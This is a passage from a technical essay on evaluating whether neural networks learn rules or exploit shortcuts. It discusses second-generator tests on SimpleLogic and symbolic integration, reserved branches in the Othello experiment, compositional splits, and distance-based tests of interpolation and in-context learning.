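Stratifying works when the experimenter knows which feature to balance. A second generator, which draws from the same input space with different probabilities, is a broader test. The correct answer for each input stays the same, so a network that has learned the rule should do as well as before.

In the biased-bit version of the running example, the accuracy of the network that always answers "odd" would fall from 76 to 50 per cent when a second generator draws fair bits. But if the training bits are fair, the ten-position vote would pass this test with practically any second generator, because every part of the input space has enough training strings, and a reserved region is needed to expose it.

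György and colleagues point out that doing well on every possible distribution is the same as doing well on every input. Testing on a second generator is one attempt to find a distribution on which the network fails. A large drop in score shows that the network has not learned the rule, while an equal score only rules out a failure on that distribution.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind the random-label experiment, applied this test to logic problems in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem in their input space, SimpleLogic, is a short text containing facts, rules and a query. For example, the only fact might be that Alice is calm, and the rules might be that calm people are kind and that kind, tidy people are happy. The query "kind" is then true, and "happy" is false because nothing proves that Alice is tidy. Any such problem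 can be solved by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. The number of steps needed is the problem's depth, which ranged from 0 to 6.

Drawing uniformly from this space would be useless, because over 99.99 per cent of the problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote two generators, each able to produce every problem in the space. The rule-first generator sets the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, selects a query and computes the answer. The label-first generator sets which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels.

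They drew 80,000 problems per depth from each generator and trained BERT, a transformer already trained on ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last row is a baseline for the rule-first problems, calculated from the shares of true and false queries reported in *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024), which reused the data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
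|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Always the commoner answer at that depth | Rule-first | 80 | 75 | 65 | 54 | 60 | 70 | 76 |

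Both networks would have passed a test on a random validation split. Testing them on the second generator showed that neither had learned to reason through long chains. The label-first network did especially badly. On rule-first problems, it did no better than the baseline from depth 1 onwards. Its scores seem to recover at greater depths, but only because most of the deep queries are false.

Training on both generators did not solve the problem. The network scored 95.6 per cent at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture, but only 55.2 per cent on problems from a slightly altered label-first generator that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

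Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT can represent the rule, although training did not find the right parameters. They set the parameters by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one step of the procedure. This network has the same twelve layers as the trained one and solves every problem up to depth 10.

### The number of rules as a shortcut

The model learned statistical clues instead. Adding a rule can never make a provable query unprovable, so queries are more likely to be true in problems with more rules. Among rule-first problems, 49.9 per cent of queries were true when there were 38 rules, compared with 92.7 per cent when there were 80.

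To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a clue, Zhang and colleagues balanced the data so that half the problems with each number of rules were true. If a share q of the problems with a given number of rules are true, and q is more than half, only a share 2(1 − q) of them can be kept. Of 2,322 problems with 80 rules, that leaves 339. The researchers therefore generated ten times as many problems as they needed and discarded most of them, and even then balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules. On balanced test data, the accuracy of the network trained on the original data fell from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent at depth 6, so it had been using the number of rules. A network trained on balanced data did better on label-first problems at that depth, with 68.1 per cent instead of 57.3, but was still far from reliable.

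Other clues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. Combinations of these clues were even stronger. Among problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a particular average rule length, 99.1 per cent of the queries were true, and balancing these problems alone would take about 56 times as much data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues is infeasible.

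That conclusion depends partly on how they removed the clues. *To See the Unseen* (2026) uses a similar rule-first generator but balances the answers by picking a true statement as the query half the time. This takes almost no extra work, and it also means that nothing that can be counted in the facts and rules alone predicts the answer, because the query is equally likely to be true or false whatever the facts and rules are, provided each problem contains both a true and a false statement to choose from. Clues that involve the query would survive, such as the number of rules that have it as their conclusion, and selecting problems by depth afterwards could bring some of the old clues back.

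### Training on single steps

Enström and colleagues instead changed what the network learns to output. They first repeated the original experiment and found the same failure, with their rule-first BERT falling to 50.0 per cent on label-first problems at depth 6. They then compared two systems built on BART, a transformer that generates text. One learned to write a whole proof ending in "true" or "false". The other learned to name one applicable rule at a time, and an ordinary program checked the rule, added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated problem to the network.

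The whole-proof network still relied on shortcuts. After training on label-first problems, it had learned that the answer to long problems is usually "false". It scored 76.5 per cent on rule-first problems of depth 6, but about 76 per cent of those queries were false, and it recognised only 3 per cent of the true ones.

The single-step system scored above 99.8 per cent overall for every pairing of training and test generator, and its lowest score at depth 6 was 99.25 per cent. Training on intermediate steps largely removed the failure, but the experiment does not show that the steps alone were responsible. The checking program kept track of the proof between steps, so the network only had to find a rule whose conditions were already among the facts. Cutting the proofs into steps also produced almost four million training examples from fewer than a million problems. The whole-proof network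 was also a weak comparison, because it scored only 84.5 per cent on rule-first problems even after training on them. A fairer test would give both networks the same number of examples and the same checker.

Its few remaining errors included synonyms, such as "courageous" where the rule had "fearless", a tendency BART had acquired from ordinary text. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) describes a SimpleLogic test set that would reveal such tendencies, because its vocabulary is random character strings. This test set changes only the vocabulary, not the logic, so it tests something different from the label-first generator.

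Theory also suggests that the mix of easy and hard problems matters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a simplified transformer on chains of n links, where the right method is to move one link forward at a time. The paper proves that training finds this method in a number of steps polynomial in n if a fixed share of the training examples is easy. The guarantee holds for any test distribution, which is the kind of success György and colleagues ask for. The proof requires training examples that are either easy or very hard, but in the paper's experiments training also worked with examples in between. Charton's results with small numbers also suggest that the mix matters.

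### Forward and backward generators

A generator's bias is hardest to avoid when the correct answers are hard to compute. Lample and Charton produced integrals in three ways.

- The forward generator draws a random formula and asks an algebra program to integrate it. It keeps only the formulas that the program can solve, and these tend to be short problems with long answers.
- The backward generator draws a random formula as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. This is fast and always works, but produces long problems with short answers.
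- The third generator uses integration by parts, a textbook identity, to derive new integrals from known ones. Its problems are also short.

The next table shows how often each network solved new problems when it was allowed 50 attempts.

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
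| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Lample and Charton say the backward network had learned that integration tends to shorten formulas. It failed on problems as simple as x⁵ sin(x), whose integral is much longer than the problem.

These drops are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the drops on SimpleLogic, because the generators barely overlap in length. The average backward problem had 70 tokens, and the longest forward problem had 69. The forward network therefore had to handle problems longer than any it had seen, and a network can fail at that even if its method works on short ones. The backward network had a similar difficulty with answers, which never exceeded 75 tokens in training but could run to 508 on forward problems. A cleaner test would match the lengths of the two generators' problems and answers.

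The high scores in the last row are also ambiguous, because a network trained on all three sources may simply have learned patterns specific to each. Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) point this out in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*. They propose another generator, which works backwards from the conditions under which the Risch algorithm, a general method for integration, finds an answer, and which can control the lengths of problems and answers separately. They also suggest testing on problems that no random generator made, such as 8,174 integrals from the test suite of the algebra program Maple, which was built partly from users' bug reports and requests.

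A backward generator can also leave the answer visible in the problem. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, give the example of finding the roots of a polynomial. If the generator starts from the roots 3, 5 and 7, the polynomial contains the product (x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7), and the network can read the roots from it unless the generator multiplies out the brackets.

Their own task was to find Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system of equations is stable. There is no general method for finding them, so they drew a random function first and then built a system to fit it. The simplest construction would have turned the task into ordinary integration, so they added random terms and simplified the result to hide how the system was built. They also made five systems from each function, and anyone who splits such data at random should keep all five on the same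 side of the split.

Alfarano and colleagues tested the network on random systems that a conventional solver could handle, to check that it had not merely learned to reverse the construction. It scored 73 per cent, compared with close to 100 per cent on problems like those it was trained on. They argue that a network that only reversed the construction would have scored close to zero. The network scored 35 per cent on a second forward test set, which required finding a related but weaker kind of function.

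They then mixed a few problems of this weaker kind into the million training examples. With 30 of them, the score on the second test set rose from 35 to 61 per cent, and with 300 it reached 89. The network probably learned from them what the other generator's problems and answers look like, since so few examples could hardly have taught it the mathematics from scratch. Adding such examples helps to build a better solver, but if even 30 in a million slip into the training set, the second test set no longer measures how well the network performs on an unfamiliar distribution.

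## Reserving branches and combinations

A second generator usually makes some inputs rarer without excluding them, and Alfarano and colleagues' results show how much even 30 stray examples in a million can change a score. A reserved region avoids this problem because no training example comes from it. In a discrete input space, the region is usually a branch, such as all games with a certain opening, or a combination, such as all strings with ones in three chosen positions.

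### Closing off a region

1. Write a membership test, a short program that decides whether a configuration belongs to the region, and fix it before training. An experimenter who picks the region afterwards can nearly always find one where the network happens to fail.
2. Run the test inside the generator, and discard and redraw every configuration that belongs to the region. Strings with ones in three chosen positions make up an eighth of the input space, so the generator needs about 11.4 million draws to supply ten million training examples.
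3. Run the test on intermediate states too. A game contains every board that it passes through, and a worked solution contains every step, so an example that starts outside the region may enter it later.
4. Run the test on symmetric copies too, and reserve all of them or none.
5. Check that every separate part of the reserved inputs still occurs in training. To reserve red circles, for example, the experimenter must keep red squares and blue circles.
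6. Look for other simple rules that fit the remaining data.
7. Test the network on new inputs from inside and outside the region, and compare it with a second network trained on equally many examples without the reservation. If the second network does just as badly inside the region, those inputs are simply hard.

### When another rule fits the training data

The sixth step is easy to forget. Suppose the running example has only two secret bits. The answer is then their exclusive-or, which is "odd" if exactly one of them is 1.

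| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or | Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Even | Even |
| 0 | 1 | Odd | Odd |
| 1 | 0 | Odd | Odd |
| 1 | 1 | Even | Odd |

If the experimenter reserves every string in which both bits are 1, only the first three rows remain, and "or" fits them as well as exclusive-or does. A network that learns "or" is right on all of the roughly 825 billion strings outside the reserved region and wrong on every string inside it. It scores zero in the region because it has learned a different rule that fits the training data equally well, not because it has memorised the training strings. Training may favour "or", since a single threshold on the sum of the two bits can compute it, while exclusive-or needs more than one.

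The experimenter can avoid this by reserving the strings in which three irrelevant bits are all 1. Every combination of the secret bits still occurs in training, and "or" gets about a quarter of the training examples wrong. A network that has learned exclusive-or should do as well on the reserved strings as on the rest, while a lookup table would do no better than chance on them.

With three secret bits, however, this region does not expose the ten-position majority vote. Reserving the strings with ones in all three secret positions does expose it, but the rule "exactly one secret bit is 1" then fits the training data as well as parity does. Using a mixture of secret and irrelevant bits to define the reserved strings avoids both problems. In the next table, a, b and c are secret bits, and p, q and r are irrelevant bits.

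| Reserved strings | Rival rule about as simple as parity | Ten-position vote inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = c = 1 | "Odd" if exactly one secret bit is 1 | Almost always wrong |
| p = q = r = 1 | None | Almost always right |
| a = b = p = 1 | None | Almost always wrong |

In the last case, all eight combinations of the secret bits still occur in training, with p equal to 0 when a and b are both 1. Only about 42 per cent of the training strings that differ from a reserved string in ten positions share its correct answer, so a majority vote among them is almost always wrong.

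When the mixed region is reserved, the bit c alone predicts the answer 57 per cent of the time in the remaining strings, instead of half the time. This might help training to find the secret bits, so the comparison network in the seventh step is useful here. Whatever region is reserved, some other rule also fits the remaining strings, such as "parity, except when a, b and p are all 1". A good region only ensures that these other rules are more complicated than the intended one.

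### The Othello experiment

The best-known experiment with a reserved branch uses Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on the move lists of 20 million random games. Each of the 60 squares outside the centre had its own token, and the network received no information about the board or the rules. The researchers then tested the network on nearly 3.8 million further games, checking at each step whether its most probable next move, given the moves so far, was legal.

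The network's top move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers generated another 20 million that did not open with C4, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on these games made illegal moves in 0.02 per cent of cases.

Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies which games the 0.02 per cent refers to. *Othello World*, the web page for the researchers' code, describes only the random games and a set of championship games. The researchers write that the network had seen none of the test sequences, but this would be true of any new games.

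- If all the test games opened with C4, the error rate in the removed branch is 0.02 per cent.
- If the researchers used ordinary random games, as *Large language models learn to represent the world*, an essay on the experiment, assumes, about a quarter of them opened with C4. Even if every error fell in those games, the rate there would be only about 0.08 per cent.
- If the test games used only the other three openings, the figure has no bearing on the removed branch.

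The third reading is unlikely because it would make the experiment pointless, and the other two support the researchers' conclusion. A replication should still report the C4 games separately.

The network was also much too small to store its training games. It had 25 million parameters, according to *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, and at 3.6 bits each they could hold about 90 million bits. Yamana, in *Egaroucid Technology Explanation*, counts 24.6 million possible sequences of ten moves and 1.94 billion of twelve. Ten moves are roughly enough to single out one of 20 million games, and the next two together carry about 6.3 bits. Storing only those two moves for every game would take 126 million bits and still leave out nearly 50 moves per game. If later moves carry as much information, the network could store only about 13 moves per game beyond the tenth, even at 32 bits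 per parameter.

*othello gpt 0* (2025) re-examined the original experiment by training a smaller network, with 6 million parameters, on only 2 million random games, none of which included a pass. The network's top move was illegal in 0.03 per cent of cases. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 11 bits per game, enough for three or four moves. The original experiment's legal play therefore did not depend on having 20 million games.

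### What the Othello cut leaves open

Removing the opening adds less to this evidence than one might expect, because an ordinary random validation split already tests the network on new sequences from about the twelfth move onwards. If all sequences are about equally likely, 20 million games include over half of the possible ten-move sequences but only about 1 per cent of the twelve-move ones. The network's low error rate on the new sequences rules out a lookup table of move sequences.

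Different move orders often lead to the same board, so the cut adds less than it would if a network could meet the removed boards only in that branch. For example, the moves C4, C3, D3 and the moves D3, C3, C4 produce identical boards, and the second order remains in the training set. In *The Results of Our Othello Experiment*, Takizawa found 2,958,551 different boards after ten moves, counting mirror images as one. The 24.6 million sequences reduce to about 6.1 million when counted the same way, so each board arises in about two ways on average. To reserve boards properly, the experimenter would have to check every board in every game against the list of boards reachable from C4, as the third step of the procedure requires.

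Li and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that if the network memorises boards rather than sequences, this supports their view that it forms an internal representation of the board. They also found evidence for this representation by probing the network's internal state. Repeated boards could hardly explain the low error rate, because even if every board after twelve moves could arise in ten ways, the training games would include only about a tenth of those boards.

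The four openings are also mirror images of one another. Reflecting the board in one of its diagonals turns every game that starts with C4 into one that starts with D3, so every position in the removed branch has a mirror image in games with the other three openings. The network could use this symmetry only after learning which of its 60 tokens correspond to one another, because the input does not mark any squares as mirror images. Even then, reflected copies of the training games would cover only about 4 per cent of the twelve-move sequences in the removed branch, so stored games cannot explain the result, whether reflected or not.

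The network could instead store the legal moves for each line of squares. In Othello, a move is legal if, in at least one of eight directions, it has a row of opposing discs next to it with a disc of the player's own colour at the far end, so each line can be checked separately. The board has 38 rows, columns and diagonals of at least three squares, and adding up the possible states of each gives about 131,000. A table of the legal moves for every state would take about two million bits, a small fraction of the network's estimated capacity. The network would still have to work out the current board from the moves played before it could look up each line.

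Once complete, such a table gives the same answers as the rule on every board. Removing one opening hardly changes which line states occur in training, so it cannot show whether the network learned them one by one or found the general test. Discarding every game in which a move traps five discs along the fourth row, together with the mirror images of such games, would be more revealing. The training set would still include shorter captures on that row and captures of five discs on lines that are not its mirror images. A network that had stored line states separately should fail on the reserved captures, while one that applied a general test should succeed.

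### Known parts in new combinations

That design reserves a combination but keeps each of its parts in the training data. Two older collections of language tasks made this kind of test popular. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a set of about 21,000 commands, such as "walk twice", that a network translates into a series of actions. When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, recurrent networks correctly translated over 99 per cent of the test commands. In another split, "jump" appeared in training only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" also appeared in longer commands. The networks then correctly translated only about 1 per cent of longer commands containing "jump".

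In SCAN, the training set contained every word of the test commands, but "jump" never appeared next to another word. Keysers and colleagues addressed this in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020), which introduced CFQ, a collection of questions that a network turns into database queries. They split the data so that individual words and grammar rules were about equally frequent in training and testing, while their combinations differed as much as possible. Networks that scored above 95 per cent on a random split averaged below 20 per cent on these splits.

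Neither result shows that the networks had merely memorised the training examples. As with exclusive-or, the training data may not have contained enough evidence for the intended answers.

### What substitution can support

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, make part of this question precise. They study tasks with two steps, in which three input tokens determine the answer

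t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

The network receives the three tokens and the answer, but never the intermediate value f₁(x₁, x₂). Suppose that f₁ gives the same value for the pairs (3, 7) and (5, 2). The two pairs then lead to the same answer whatever the third token is. If the training set contains (3, 7, 4) and (5, 2, 4) with the same answer, a learner could use the known answer for (3, 7, 8) to answer the unseen input (5, 2, 8).

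Two fragments of an input are functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions.

- The training set contains both fragments in at least k shared contexts, where the context is the rest of the input.
- The answers agree in every shared context.

Chang and colleagues then connect any two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The reachable set (k-coverage in their paper) contains every input connected to a training example by a chain of such swaps. They define pattern matching as generalisation within this set. The set depends only on the data, so an experimenter can calculate it before training and predict which test inputs pattern matching could handle.

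Reserving the strings with two ones is a poor test for exclusive-or, as the calculation confirms. The pair (1, 1) never occurs in the training set, so no training example shows that it is interchangeable with another pair, and the reachable set contains no reserved strings.

The training data gives better support for the correct answers on reserved strings when the task is three-bit parity. With the a = b = c = 1 strings reserved, ten million training strings still contain about 15 pairs that differ only in whether the first two secret positions hold (1, 1) or (0, 0), and both strings in each pair have the same answer. For each irrelevant bit, there are also about 50 pairs that differ only in that bit, again with the same answer. Swapping (1, 1) for (0, 0) and then changing irrelevant bits turns any reserved string into a training string with the correct answer. The rule "exactly one secret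 bit is 1" also fits the training data, but a learner that assumed these changes never affect the answer would choose parity.

### How much data the swaps require

Chang and colleagues tested networks on tasks with 50 tokens. They filled the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random, so that no arithmetic pattern could help, and used only 70 per cent of each table's entries in training. This left about 61,000 possible inputs, from which they drew the training set. One test set contained new combinations of table entries that occurred in training. The other, a control, contained inputs that needed at least one entry absent from training.

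With 5,000 training examples, every test input in the first set was reachable with one shared context per swap, but one shared context was not enough in practice. In a longer experiment with 10,000 examples and 50,000 epochs, the network learned inputs sooner and more reliably when they were reachable with more shared contexts per swap. Accuracy on inputs outside the reachable set stayed at chance, about 2 per cent.

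The researchers prove how much data is needed to put all the new combinations within reach. For n tokens, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training examples must grow as

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

A rough calculation explains the exponent. There are n² possible first pairs, or about n for each intermediate value. Each pair occurs in about N/n² training examples, spread over n possible third tokens, so two interchangeable pairs share about N²/n⁵ contexts. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly its k-th power. Each pair must share at least k contexts with at least one of its roughly n interchangeable partners, so n(N²/n⁵)^k must be at least about 1. Solving for N gives the formula.

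The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. In the experiments it was 2.26, close to the formula's 2.25 for k = 2, and it was nearly the same for networks from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At this rate, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by about 4.8, while the input space grows eightfold. For tasks with three steps, the exponent rose to 2.58, but it fell to 1.76 when the network also learned to write out the intermediate values.

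With 50 tokens, the network went from failing on new combinations to getting them all right at around 20,000 training examples, about a third of the possible inputs. Exactly where this jump occurs depends on how long the network is trained, and the researchers stopped training 100 epochs after it had fitted its training set. In the longer experiment, the network learned many of the new combinations with half as many examples.

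A network can reach a perfect score by learning the table entries and how to chain them. Both tables are random, so they contain no compact rule, and the jump does not mean the network has discovered one. If a task does have a compact rule, the experimenter can reserve inputs outside the reachable set for testing. Success on those inputs requires more than swaps, although failure, as with exclusive-or, may only mean that the training data did not determine the answer.

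Swaps also work poorly when one token affects the answer in two ways. In another task, the second token was an input to both f₁ and f₂, so two pairs with the same intermediate value were interchangeable only if they also shared the second token. Even when trained on 50,000 examples, which covered most of the possible inputs, the network failed to generalise fully under the usual training schedule. After 36,000 epochs it scored 96 per cent on new combinations without forming a single representation of the intermediate value. Its internal activity still grouped inputs by the intermediate value and the second token together.

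### Different combinations that do the same thing

Reserving a combination achieves little if another combination in the training set has the same effect. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this can inflate results. The networks received the names of several functions and a six-letter string, and had to apply the functions in order and output the result. They were tested on sequences of functions that had not occurred in training.

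In one version, each function replaced every letter with another according to a random one-to-one table, so different sequences of functions gave different overall results. Networks trained only on final answers got none of the unseen sequences right, whether the sequences had two functions or six. The same kind of network was almost perfect when the sequences were padded with a function that does nothing. "Shift, nothing, sort" and "shift, sort, nothing" count as different sequences but do the same thing, so a random split puts many such equivalent pairs partly in the training set and partly in the test set.

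Different sequences of ordinary string functions can give the same result even without padding. For example, extracting the vowels, sorting them and keeping the most frequent letter often gives the same result as doing these steps in another order. Pruthi and colleagues took steps to separate such sequences.

1. They ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings.
2. They linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1 per cent of the strings.
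3. They put all sequences joined by a chain of links into one class.
4. They assigned whole classes to training or testing.

When the training and test sets shared no classes, accuracy on unseen sequences was 4 per cent, compared with 70 per cent when every test sequence had a relative in the training set. This result depends heavily on the threshold for linking sequences. When the researchers linked only sequences that agreed on at least 95 per cent of strings, accuracy was 84 per cent, still with no shared classes, because many partly equivalent sequences remained split between the training and test sets. Splitting by class can also change which functions appear in which positions, which may explain some of the drop. The random letter tables give cleaner evidence, since an ordinary random split was enough to bring the score to zero.

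That zero does not prove that such networks cannot combine functions. There are at most 36 sequences of two functions, and their letter tables total about 4,400 bits, so a network can easily store each table separately. Training also provides little evidence that pairs of inputs can be swapped. The task has the same form as Chang and colleagues' two-step task if we treat the first function's name and a letter as the first two tokens and the second function's name as the third. Two interchangeable pairs then share only about three contexts in training. Chang and colleagues found that networks learn such weakly supported inputs late, if at all, and Pruthi and colleagues trained for only 100 to 200 epochs. Longer training with more functions to choose from would test this explanation.

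Networks that also learned to output every intermediate result were nearly perfect on unseen sequences of the same length, but they too depended on where the functions had occurred in training. Pruthi and colleagues gradually increased the difference between training and testing in how often each function appeared in each position. Accuracy fell steadily, both for these networks and for those trained only on final answers. The fifth step of the procedure therefore needs to count each part by position and by neighbouring part, because checking only that each part occurs somewhere would have missed this problem.

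Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3-8B, a language model, when it predicted the output of short programs. Training on other implementations of the tested functions raised accuracy substantially, even after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings. Training on unrelated functions helped very little.

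## Reserving regions by distance and by size

When inputs can be compared by distance or size, the experimenter can reserve for testing every input beyond a certain distance from the training examples, or above a certain size, though the cutoff is hard to choose. A network that blends the answers of similar training examples should do worse on test inputs farther from those examples, while one that has learned the rule should not.

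### The convex hull

The usual definition of interpolation and extrapolation relies on the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A network interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside, however the network arrives at its answer.

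In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed that the definition stops being useful when each input consists of many numbers, because practically every new point then lies outside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the training points. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero if N is below 2^(d/2)/d. In 100 dimensions, this bound is about 11 trillion points.

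They also state that a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull once N exceeds this number, but far more points are needed. A point is inside only if there are training points beyond it in every direction. In 100 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. For half of all random points, the slice of the ball further out in the same direction holds less than one part in 10^90 of the volume, so even with trillions of training points, almost certainly none would fall in it. Correcting this error strengthens their conclusion.

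The same is true of images. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained image network to describe each image by 512 numbers, then kept a random selection of those numbers. When they kept 10, 92 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. The share fell to 21 per cent with 20 numbers and to zero with 30.

In the running example, the 40-bit strings are corners of a 40-dimensional cube, and no corner lies inside the convex hull of the others. Every new string therefore counts as extrapolation, even if it differs from a training string in only one irrelevant bit. By this definition, the ten-position vote always extrapolates on new strings, although it only blends the answers of similar strings.

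### Distance to the training examples

Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network generalises and that researchers need a better geometric definition. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argued in reply that the relevant space has far fewer dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot trained image networks whose last hidden layer had 128 units, then trained a second network to compress those values into a few numbers and reconstruct the original values from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy. In these small spaces, nearly all test pictures lay inside the hull.

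With each picture described by 16 numbers, only about half of the test pictures lay outside the hull, so the hull could be compared with a simpler measure, the distance to the nearest training picture. That distance predicted mistakes better than the hull did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also suggests that distance matters, since it finds that test pictures lie only a limited distance outside the hull.

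However, the evidence from the last hidden layer is partly circular. That layer groups pictures by class, so a picture that the network can't classify tends to fall between groups, far from the training pictures. The distance may then measure the network's uncertainty rather than how unusual the picture is. The experimenter should therefore define a reserved region using a distance that does not depend on the trained network.

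A distance test also works only if blending gets worse with distance, which is not true of every task. Suppose the experimenter reserves all strings within ten positions of one chosen string. About 21,000 of the ten million training strings then differ from the chosen string in exactly 11 positions. Each has the same answer as the chosen string with a probability of 53 per cent, so the majority answer among them is still right practically every time. For parity, a region defined by particular bits is a much better test.

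### Learning a task from examples in the input

Distance is more useful when the rule changes smoothly. The clearest experiments use linear functions, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

In these experiments, each training example has its own random list of weights. If the weights were fixed, as the secret positions are in the running example, the network could store them in its parameters. The network receives a prompt containing several inputs with their answers, followed by a new input whose answer it must predict. To do this, it has to work out the weights from the prompt without changing its parameters. This ability is called in-context learning, and each list of weights is one task.

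In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on such prompts in 20 dimensions. Least squares, a standard method, finds the weights exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

Garg and colleagues then calculated the error that a lookup table of tasks would give. Training had included 32 million weight lists, and choosing the best of them for each test prompt would still give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 different lists did about as well as the original, although the best of those lists would give an error of about 0.5. The network must therefore have learned to calculate the weights.

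Most of these tests drew tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they amount to a random validation split over tasks. Testing whether the method works for any linear function requires reserving some of the tasks.

### Tasks from part of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reserved tasks by angle. Each task was a vector of ten weights with length 1, so it was a point on the surface of a sphere.

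1. They chose one point as the pole and drew training tasks only from a cap around it, meaning all points within an angle φ of the pole. At 90 degrees the cap is half the sphere, and at 180 degrees it is the whole sphere.
2. They trained 12 transformers, with φ going from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. Each prompt had 50 examples, and the inputs followed the same distribution throughout.
3. They tested each network on tasks from narrow bands, five degrees wide, at different distances from the pole. The furthest band was on the opposite side of the sphere, from 175 to 180 degrees.

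Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including on the opposite side. Adding random noise to the answers moved the transition to about 135 degrees.

These angles make the untrained region sound larger than it is. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, 90 degrees from the pole. The share of the surface in a cap is

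∫₀^φ sin⁸θ dθ / ∫₀^π sin⁸θ dθ,

which comes to 94 per cent at 120 degrees. The next table compares this with an ordinary sphere in three dimensions.

| Angle of the cap | Share of the sphere in 3 dimensions | Share of the sphere in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 63% | 78% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99.3% |

The networks that generalised everywhere had therefore trained on tasks from nearly the whole sphere. The tests had to use narrow bands, because 94 per cent of tasks drawn at random from the whole sphere would have fallen in the training cap.

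The result still rules out simple interpolation from the nearest training task. Tasks on the opposite side are at least 55 degrees from the edge of a 120-degree cap. A learner that used the nearest training task would have an error of about 0.9 there, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. The share of the sphere inside the cap can't set the threshold either, because Goddard and colleagues also found a transition near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where a quarter of the sphere lies outside the cap. Using two or three layers instead of ten did not move the transition.

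### Why a perfect learner could fail outside the cap

Failure outside a small cap does not show that a network has memorised its training tasks. A learner that follows Bayes' rule starts with a probability for every possible task, raises the probability of tasks that fit the examples in the prompt, and lowers the rest. If it has learned the training distribution perfectly, it starts by giving every task outside the cap a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that. When the answers are noisy and the true task lies outside, the learner settles near the closest task in the cap, however many examples it receives. (Without noise, no task in the cap fits the examples, so Bayes' rule gives no answer at all.)

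This learner has the lowest possible average error on new tasks from the cap, and it needs no stored examples. It fails on tasks outside the cap because it has correctly learned that the generator never produces them.

The networks trained on small caps behaved partly like Bayesian learners. With only a few examples in the prompt, they did better than least squares on tasks from their own cap, so they must have been using what they had learned about the cap. But they were not perfect Bayesian learners, because networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more did better on tasks from the opposite side of the sphere than they could have by using the closest task in the cap.

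The transition probably happens because knowing the cap becomes less useful as the cap grows. Ten noise-free examples determine the weights even without that knowledge, so a network trained on a large cap loses little by using a general method. Noise makes each example less informative, so knowing the cap helps more, which would explain why the transition comes later when the examples are noisy.

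### Three outcomes in 480 networks

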